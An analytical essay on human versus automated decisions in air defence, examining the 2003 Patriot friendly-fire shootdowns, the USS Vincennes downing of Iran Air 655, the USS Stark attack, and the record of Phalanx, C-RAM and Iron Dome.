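US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the share against friendly aircraft at 18%, a rate the Army found unacceptable.

A pilot would care more about the risk on each flight. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and about 60 Patriot batteries, up to 40 of them American. It estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft were "in the millions".

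| Denominator | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sightings, if all 60 batteries saw every flight | About 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row understates Patriot's error rate, since no battery saw every flight, and batteries with launchers on standby could not have fired on the aircraft they saw. The rate is also uncertain because it rests on only two events, and a standard 95% interval runs from about one shootdown in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000. But even the lowest rate in that range would matter in that airspace, where the Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

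These rates also reflect the decisions of both the computer and its supervisors. Riggs reports that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks, some of them friendly aircraft and others nothing. Before the invasion he was in a command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told him they had almost fired on a Navy F-18. His sources say that the day after White's death, the battery that had fired on him saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers distrusted the system and held fire. If Riggs is right, people rejected nearly all the false tracks, and an unsupervised battery would probably have shot down more aircraft.

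Missed engagements are harder to count. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight certain successes and one probable. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), said Patriots should have stopped nine more. She started from the 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's report and subtracted the nine intercepts, one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of range.

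Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to Central Command, crews did not fire at six incoming missiles because of where they were going to land. If those six are among Samson's nine, three remain unexplained. The Arms Control Association also found that the Army's history did not fully account for the missiles that Patriots failed to target.

### Mislabelled jets or radar ghosts?

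Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* offers a technical explanation. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a second Patriot radar nearby is working in the same mode, its pulse can also bounce off an aircraft and reach the first radar slightly later. The first radar then registers a "ghost", an extra object further away in the same direction.

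In Postol's example the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves the distance to allow for the return trip, so the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. The ghost also appears higher because the beam slopes upwards, so a jet nine kilometres up and 20 kilometres away along the beam would produce a ghost almost 16 kilometres up. Postol argued that for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

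His title calls this a guess, but parts of it have support. Hawley also attributes the false track in the Hornet case to electromagnetic interference, though he does not trace it to neighbouring Patriots. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that the Army had not told units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

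The Defense Science Board's published summary attributes the shootdowns to poor identification friend or foe (IFF), weak links between air-defence systems, and software and displays poorly suited to the conditions. It does not mention ghost tracks. Nobody outside the Army can determine whether they played a part, and perhaps nobody inside it can either, since Riggs reports that none of the data recorders were working in the battalion that shot down the Hornet.

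The explanation fits the Hornet better than the Tornado. The RAF board described the Tornado as a real aircraft whose descent met loose criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Postol objected that a jet flying below the speed of sound should never have been mistaken for a HARM, which flies at about twice that speed. Loose criteria may explain the error, but the RAF board did not publish the speeds they allowed.

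Postol also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because two of them had turned sharply to reach aircraft far from the predicted path. Hawley's account explains this without a fault. The interceptors fired at the Hornet were the newer PAC-3 type, which carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by colliding with it. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the Hornet.

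If Postol is right about the Hornet, the two neighbouring batteries' radars created each other's false missile tracks, so their reports were not independent. The second report should barely have raised anyone's confidence that the missile was real.

### Would a faster response have helped?

The RAF board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led to its reclassification. A quicker crew would have shot it down sooner, with less information about its flight path.

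Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide, so it is unclear how many times they could have checked the track before firing. The RAF board estimated about a minute and FlightGlobal less than a minute. Hawley's 2007 report puts it at under ten seconds, but he does not show how he got the figure. FlightGlobal also reports that the battery destroyed the Tornado from 25 kilometres away. At that distance, a missile flying at twice the speed of sound would have been about 40 seconds from impact. A jet at 250 metres a second would have needed 100 seconds to reach the battery, and was not going to hit it. Misclassifying the jet as a missile therefore also made the deadline look much closer than it was.

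Whether the crew had a minute or ten seconds to decide, the shootdown gives no reason to want faster decisions. If it had a minute, lack of time did not force the error. The crew could have watched for longer or called the neighbouring battery, but it had been trained to engage early. If it had ten seconds, it could have checked very little, and the Army would have had to prevent the error beforehand, for example by narrowing the criteria and loading the codes.

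The pressure was more obvious in the Hornet case. Riggs had heard intelligence briefings predicting chemical missile attacks around Karbala, and the operators believed a missile was coming at them. Commanders had introduced standby so that people could check a target again before firing, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order meant to start that check let them fire without it.

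A one-tab speed check might not have exposed the error if, as Postol argued, a ghost can have a missile's speed. But useful evidence seems to have been available, since the officers at the southern battery looked at the flight data and held fire, and the Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to abort the shot after launch.

The stakes may also have made crews more willing to fire. Bertuccelli (2004), in the MIT course project *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, compares the thousands of people who might die if a crew let a missile through with the handful aboard an aircraft. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average when the odds that the track is hostile exceed 1 to 500. Nine missiles among 41,000 flights give starting odds of about 1 to 4,500, so evidence that raised the odds about ninefold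 would be enough to justify firing. A commander who expected chemical warheads could therefore defend a very low firing threshold, and would shoot down some friendly aircraft as a result, however fast the computer was.

### Nine intercepts at human pace

Speed was important to the nine intercepts. None of the missiles that Patriots engaged caused damage or loss of life. Army commanders said the first intercept, on 20 March, protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters of the 101st Airborne Division in Kuwait.

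Crews may have had time to make the engagement decisions themselves, without the automatic mode. Bertuccelli estimated that the steps of such an engagement take 50 to 100 seconds: 20 to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load the data. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, and an Army timeline that Postol reproduced allowed about 40 seconds for it to rise above the horizon and appear on the data network.

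With the two delays added together, the crew fires its interceptor 90 to 140 seconds after the missile launches, leaving 40 to 90 seconds of a three-minute flight. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the missile and has to hit it at least 15 seconds before impact, the quickest crew has 55 seconds to spare and the slowest has five. Most of the nine intercepts were therefore probably possible with a person approving each shot, though a slow crew would not have had time to fire again.

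The estimate is rough. It may also be optimistic, because coalition commanders wanted to destroy missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, and intercepting them earlier would use up some of the spare time. Hawley considers the mechanics of a ballistic-missile engagement too complex and fast for people to carry out directly, but a computer can calculate the intercept while a person decides whether to allow it. Coyle told SpaceNews that giving operators more say would probably not add much time.

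The automatic mode is most useful when many missiles arrive at once, and Iraq never launched such an attack. The 40 US batteries had nine engagements in 30 days, or about one per battery every 130 days. The Defense Science Board observed that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### What changed afterwards

After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew their crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They now needed permission for every shot, and Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Patriots did not fire again during the war, but Iraq launched no more missiles for them to intercept, so nobody learned whether the procedure would have led to deaths. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

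The British concentrated on the transponder. The RAF's commander-in-chief at Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. By 2004 the RAF planned to fit all its Tornado GR4s with new IFF equipment by mid-2007. The Defense Science Board also called for a fix to Mode 4 and for safe return corridors, which could protect an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

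The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried out a new battalion-level Fire Coordination Center because it judged that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. It added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested the new software and command arrangements in 2006. In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

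## Would more automation have prevented the Vincennes shootdown?

The Vincennes shootdown is the one most likely to support the claim that a machine would have made fewer mistakes. The cruiser's computer recorded the aircraft's height and transponder code correctly, but the crew misreported both. In both Patriot shootdowns, fifteen years later, a computer classified a friendly aircraft as a missile before anyone decided to fire.

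The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar, missiles, and computers able to follow several hundred ships and aircraft at once. The US Navy sent it to the Persian Gulf in the spring of 1988, when Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships during their war. On 3 July the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a routine half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and most of the operators' button presses.

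### Six and a half minutes

That morning Iranian gunboats had fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship had gone after them with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. The two ships opened fire at 06:43 GMT. The airliner took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Its normal route to Dubai passed over the fighting.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the tapes (feet) | What happened |
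|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,200 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | The air-warfare officer proposes to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
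| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,200 | Crew members start to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 13,000 | The first missile launches |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The crew therefore had about six and a half minutes to react, much longer than the Patriot crews had. But Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat only about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in its combat information centre. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

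The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles a year earlier, and the Navy had since told captains they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a naval battle in April. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

Two of the crew thought they heard a report of an F-14 in the first minute, but the firm identification came from a mistake with the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Only military aircraft send Mode II replies, while airliners and military aircraft both send Mode III. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit. The identification supervisor queried it on a separate device that accepts replies only from a distance the operator sets. He selected the airliner as it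 left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but did not adjust the distance as it moved. The device was still accepting replies from the airport when it received a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent it, because atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main computer, which matches each reply to a track, never attached the code to Flight 655.

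Checking the airline schedule could have corrected the mistake. Iran Air listed only one departure from Bandar Abbas before noon, Flight 655 at 09:50 local time. It left at 10:17, and the next flight was due at 12:40. Samuel Cox, the Navy's chief historian, reports that the sailor who checked found no matching flight. In *The Fog of War* (2018), he attributes this partly to the flight's delay, the dark room and the time difference between Iran and Dubai.

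US ships sent between nine and twelve radio warnings, depending on the account, and got no answer. According to Cox, the Vincennes sent seven on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Some warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the international distress frequency. An attacker would have stayed silent too, so the pilot's silence was weak evidence of hostility. US crews had little experience of challenging airliners, since only two of the 150 challenges they issued in the previous month had gone to commercial flights.

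### A climbing airliner, a descending fighter

Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an F-14 would normally send out. Waiting gave him almost another minute and a half, but the reports reaching him became less accurate during that time. Several crew members told investigators that the aircraft had been descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it climbed the whole time, at no more than about 385 knots.

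| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | Height that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (one operator); 11,000 feet (another) |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 miles, as the missile hit | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories may date from after the shot. Fogarty found that one operator's figure of 7,800 feet matched the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. The mistaken version still reached the public, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor.

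Most of the false reports before the shot came from the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers over an internal voice circuit. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, so the officers depended on him or on small numerical displays at their own consoles. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the false reports. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment".

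Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator had misread his display or had called out only distances, which others took for altitudes. The aircraft was 12 miles away when it was at about 12,000 feet, so a countdown of "twelve, eleven, ten" in miles could have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet.

The air-warfare officer passed the reports to Rogers without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

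Critics have disputed the psychological explanation on several grounds. According to Rogers's memoir, quoted in Roberts's *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), the medical team's own draft called it "highly implausible" that five or more operators had shared the same misperception. If the quotation is accurate, it weakens Fogarty's account. However, the operators shared a voice circuit, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had formed their opinions independently. Psychologists who testified to Congress in October 1988 blamed judgement under stress, but they relied on Fogarty's report and had not examined the crew.

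Rogers's alternative explanation involves track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The automated data link between the ships matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, tested this explanation statistically in her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). She concludes that the data support Rogers and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

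The recorded speeds support this explanation. The Vincennes's own report after the shootdown gave the aircraft's speed as 445 knots, close to the 448 knots on the tapes for the Navy jet and well above the airliner's. But anyone who called up the Navy jet's data should also have seen that it was 110 miles away. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, though someone could still have used an old track number. The available records cannot settle the matter, because the ship did not tape its internal voice circuits and analysts could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

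### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its radar also showed a steady climb. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had the crew send a warning and aim a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which a fighter would probably have detected and reacted to. The aircraft did not react. Two of his sailors judged that it was a routine flight carrying pilgrims, and a witness said people in the Sides's combat information centre shouted that it was an airliner.

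Carlson decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Cox writes that Carlson thought the first aircraft was a civilian airliner, but Fogarty's timeline lists Carlson's reasons as the aircraft's path past his ship, the lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason suggests he had not ruled out an F-14.

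The Sides is good evidence that a crew could interpret the data correctly in the time available, even with a simpler radar than the Vincennes had. It is weaker evidence that Rogers should have done so. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying straight at it. Wrongly holding fire would therefore have put Carlson's ship in less danger, so he could require stronger evidence before firing.

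According to Cox, Carlson did not tell the Vincennes what he thought because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than his own. The Vincennes's reputation for advanced technology thus helped keep a correct human judgement from reaching Rogers. Rogers had also taken tactical command of the Sides only minutes earlier.

### What would a machine have done differently?

If the Vincennes's computer had controlled its missiles in automatic mode, using only its own tracks, it would have had the airliner's correct height, speed and IFF code. It would have kept following the airliner whatever track number the crew used, and misheard reports or lapses in concentration during a sharp turn would not have affected it. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computer data, he "might not have engaged".

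The computer would also have avoided several mistakes at the consoles. A less redacted version of the Department of Defense inquiry's findings lists them second by second. Before Rogers turned the key, the missile supervisor asked the computer more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar to the target. Each request failed because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the procedure. One officer recalled that the aircraft veered towards the Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate it with a guidance radar. But the tapes show that no guidance radar was assigned until after Rogers turned the key, so the turn he remembered was probably not a reaction to one. Faster equipment or better-trained operators might have let the ship fire sooner, but that would not have helped the passengers.

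Some errors would have remained even with more automation. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" within its first minute because a standing order required it. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the crew would have kept that label and probably acted the same way. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Both men were defending a decision not to punish anyone, and their view is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it because the report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the shot, when Rogers already had permission to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But Rogers also had permission when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he waited. A correct report of a climb might have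 made him wait again.

The computer's decision would have depended on criteria that people had entered beforehand. The first paragraph on the ship's combat settings is blacked out in the published report, so the public does not know what the ship would have fired at in automatic mode. The report does include one rule for labelling tracks.

| If the computer fired on tracks that were ... | Flight 655 | The risk of a missed engagement |
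|---|---|---|
| Above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots (the ship's actual rule for labelling a track "assumed enemy") | Not fired on | Almost any aircraft could attack |
| Unidentified, approaching, silent and within 20 miles | Fired on almost a minute and a half before Rogers decided | Small |
| The same, except those climbing with a civilian code | Not fired on while it climbed | A fighter could imitate an airliner |
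| The same, except those above 25,000 feet | Fired on | An aircraft could attack from high altitude |

The most tempting rule, which spares climbing aircraft with civilian codes, would have protected Flight 655 only until it levelled off. Air traffic control had cleared the flight to only 14,000 feet, so it would have levelled off about six miles from the ship, some 20 seconds after the moment the missile hit. The rule would then have allowed the computer to fire. The 25,000-foot limit resembles a policy that Fogarty proposed after the disaster, under which US ships would presume that an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran was harmless only above that height. Flight 655 would have remained suspect under that policy.

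A rule that spares aircraft with civilian codes would also give an attacker an easy disguise. Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode, including the civilian one, and had sometimes followed airline routes. The ship's radar could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Speed didn't help much either, because Airbuses usually climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. A computer could have measured speed hundreds of times in six minutes and still not have come much closer to identifying the type of aircraft. Fogarty observed that the Navy's weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate a target.

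Better evidence would have had to come from other sources. Fogarty considered visual identification the only certain method, but the Vincennes had no fighters overhead. A live link to air traffic control would have identified the flight at once, but US ships had too few civilian-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and speak to controllers at the same time. A computer with the airline schedule would have matched the aircraft to Flight 655 only if a programmer had allowed for delays of at least 27 minutes. All of these remedies had to be prepared before the engagement.

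Captain Rogers's decision to pursue the gunboats into Iranian waters also shortened the time available, because even a radar with Aegis's range gives little warning of an aircraft taking off 47 miles away. Cox reports that the task force commander did not know the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when he approved the attack on the gunboats, and that some other officers in the area thought Rogers had created his own predicament. Critics in Newsweek and on ABC television blamed an overeager captain and said the Navy had covered up the ship's location. An automatic firing mode would not have changed where the ship was.

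A computer firing under sensible rules would probably not have shot down Flight 655, because the errors that made it look like an attacking fighter were mostly human. But Aegis could have helped without authority to fire. It already had the plane's correct altitude, and showing it on the large screens might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

### What the Navy did next

Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a private letter of censure for passing on unchecked reports, but Carlucci had it withdrawn. Rogers later received a medal for his service in command. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had already reported, citing Pentagon sources, that the operators misread their data under pressure. The official findings also cleared Aegis. Crowe said the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type.

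The proposed remedies nevertheless included changes to the machine. Fogarty proposed showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF distance setting follow the selected track. He also wanted the Navy to practise shooting at drones while other drones imitated airliners, to test crews on holding fire as well as hitting targets. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

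After Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress in warship crews, the Office of Naval Research sponsored a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) through the 1990s. Part of the programme designed better displays for officers who have to judge ambiguous contacts quickly. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, describes the aim of this work as building a decision aid based on research into how people make decisions. One of the prototype's six modules plotted an aircraft's height against its distance over time, so that a climb appeared as a rising line, and another showed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track.

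The researchers had eight experienced Navy teams run simulated air-defence scenarios with and without the prototype. With it, teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, noticed more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The last result suggests fewer missed engagements. None of the three measures covers how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the error that prompted the programme. The sample was also small, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of being hit.

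The other part of TADMUS trained teams to share information and check one another. In one early experiment, training significantly changed how teams performed, while the level of stress imposed had no clear effect. This gives some reason to doubt that stress caused the Vincennes errors, although the stress in the experiment may have been too mild to show an effect. The programme first developed the displays and the training separately, and *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes plans to combine them in the final phase. As budgets and crews shrank, the Navy moved more of its training on board ship, and McCarthy, Johnston and Paris used the research to build a self-paced trainer for sailors to use there.

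The decision aid left the choice to fire with the captain and gave him a clearer view of the information the computer already had. Even so, Aegis ships have continued to misidentify aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter.

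## Where has machine speed prevented losses?

The best evidence that machine speed prevents losses comes from threats that are seconds away, when a crew that does not fire in time can lose the ship or the base. The usual example is the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi jet hit with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun built to stop such missiles, but the gun did not fire.

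### Eleven minutes on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack, and the U.S. Navy (2018) later released his report with the opinions blacked out. The table gives his timings. The distances at 20:58 and 21:07 come from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

| Local time | Jet's distance (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | | The operator of the automatic gun goes to the toilet |
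| 20:58 | 70 | The ship's radar detects the jet |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send a warning; the officer in charge says "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The jet turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The jet launches its first missile; the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | 12 | The jet launches its second missile; the ship sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | 10 | The ship's fire-control radar locks on to the jet; the first missile hits |

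The crew had eleven minutes between first detection and the first hit, several minutes more than the Vincennes crew had before firing. Nobody used that time to decide whether to fire. The captain had also known about the jet for almost an hour, because a US radar plane had been tracking it from 200 miles away.

The crew had expected the Iraqi aircraft to fly past. Iraq was close to being an ally, and its aircraft flew over US warships every day. In the previous nine months they had flown 330 missions against shipping and hit 40 ships, none of them American. The risk of an attack on a US ship was very low, and the crew treated it as zero.

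The ship's automatic aircraft tracking was broken, so a sailor followed the jet by hand. Another sailor had silenced the audible missile warning because it went off too easily and distracted him.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterwards that the crew had only a few seconds to act once the lookout saw the missile. He told reporters he normally kept the gun out of automatic because it might shoot at low-flying friendly aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An industry source disputed this reason in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, saying a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. Unnamed officials said in the same article that the gun would have worked if someone had switched it to automatic.

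That is probable but not certain. The gun had intermittently failed one of its system tests, and the crew had not fired it, even for calibration, since 22 March. The missiles also came in about 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's arc, and the ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot.

The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the Stark's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the jet to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, none of which required a faster computer. The jet never turned towards the ship.

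Slow human reactions therefore explain only the last minute or two of the failure. A gun left in automatic might still have saved the ship, but mainly because it would have been searching for threats while its operator and the officers weren't on watch.

### How the fast weapons work

The Stark's gun was a Phalanx, a radar-guided six-barrelled gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) says the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, and then assess the result, by itself. Its range is roughly a mile. An Exocet flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in six seconds, during which the gun can fire about 450 rounds. A missile at 850 metres a second covers it in two seconds. Nobody can review a track in that time, so the captain must decide beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic.

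Phalanx engages only targets that are approaching, on a path that could hit the ship, and within a set range of speeds. It does not send an IFF query, so it treats a friendly aircraft that meets these criteria as a target.

In 2005 the US Army began using a land-based version, called Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM), to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. Kenney (2012) explains in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* that several radars find the incoming round and a human operator certifies the target. Loudspeakers broadcast "incoming" so that people can take cover. The gun then fires shells that explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer fragments hurt people on the ground.

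Israel's Iron Dome fires missiles at rockets, shells and drones. A battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, and it can defend up to 150 square kilometres, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. The system does not fire at rockets headed for open ground.

An unguided rocket follows a predictable curve once its motor burns out, so a system tracking it by radar can calculate where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket moving at speed v and climbing at 45 degrees lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres a second, that is about 9 kilometres away, 43 seconds later. If the radar misjudges the speed by 1%, the predicted landing point moves by 2%, or about 180 metres. A few seconds of tracking are therefore enough to tell whether the rocket will land in a town or an empty field. An airliner cannot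 fly such a curve by accident.

| Weapon | What it fires on | Time available | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a ship | Objects approaching the ship at set speeds | Two to six seconds in the last mile | A sailor at the console, or the captain by leaving it out of automatic |
| C-RAM gun on land | Rockets and shells falling towards the base | Seconds | The operator who certifies the target, and an automatic cut-off that protects friendly aircraft |
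| Iron Dome | Rockets and other objects on course for a defended place | As little as five seconds at short range | The battery's operators, who decide whether to launch |

People still take part in firing the C-RAM gun and Iron Dome. The computer finds the incoming round and works out where it will land, which a person could not do in time. A person then approves or stops a shot at a target that is already well defined.

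### Interceptions, and who counted them

*Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) reports that the C-RAM programme office counted 100 successful intercepts in Iraq between March 2006 and March 2008, and more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005. The system automatically aborted other possible engagements because its shells might have hit friendly aircraft. In its 2006 assessment, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon judged the sensing, warning and intercept functions "very effective in reducing casualties". It did not separate the casualties prevented by the gun from those prevented by people taking cover. At that point, seven bases had the warnings and only one of them had the gun.

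The programme office did not publish how many rounds the gun fired at and missed. StrategyPage's *Mobile Centurion Opens Fire* (2010) put the gun's success rate at 70 to 80% of the rockets and shells within range, but gave no source. In one well-documented attack, on Kabul airport in August 2021, the gun shot down one of five rockets. Defense Daily reported that three of the others landed outside the airfield, so the gun may have needed to stop only two.

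Israel's figures cover many more rockets, and analysts have argued over them for longer. In the eight-day Gaza war of November 2012, the Israeli military counted about 1,500 rockets. The National Interest's *Demystifying Iron Dome* reports that about 500 were heading for population centres and that Iron Dome intercepted 84% of those, though some technical experts thought the true share was much lower.

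Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, tested such claims using damage data. *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*, his article in The Conversation, compares damage claims per rocket in four wars, adjusted to make the rockets comparable. There were 4.4 claims per rocket in 2006 and 3.9 in 2008–09, before Israel had Iron Dome, then 4.3 in 2012 and 1.5 in 2014. If Iron Dome had stopped most of the dangerous rockets in 2012, damage per rocket should have fallen that year, but it did not fall until 2014.

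Armstrong (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, estimates that Iron Dome intercepted fewer than 32% of threatening rockets in 2012 and 59 to 75% in 2014. Israel's figure for 2014 was about 90%. The National Interest's *Iron Dome* explains that the two 2014 figures can both be right, because the official rate covers only the areas that batteries were defending. The 2012 figures are harder to reconcile, and Armstrong concludes that Israel may have overstated the system's performance that year. Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile-defence organisation, responds to the sceptics in *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War* (2015). The National Interest's *Rocket Killer* (2019) gives an interception rate of 86% for a two-day attack in May 2019 that involved more than 690 rockets and mortar shells.

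Interception rates are a poor measure of lives saved. Armstrong estimates that Iron Dome prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries in 2014. Even without interception, most of the rockets would have killed nobody, partly because Israelis had between 15 and 90 seconds to reach shelter after the sirens sounded. Earlier, in *Modeling Short-Range Ballistic Missile Defense and Israel's Iron Dome System*, he calculated that the system would have prevented 1,778 casualties in 2012 if it had worked as claimed. He later estimated that it prevented at most two deaths and 110 injuries in that war. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed interception rate.

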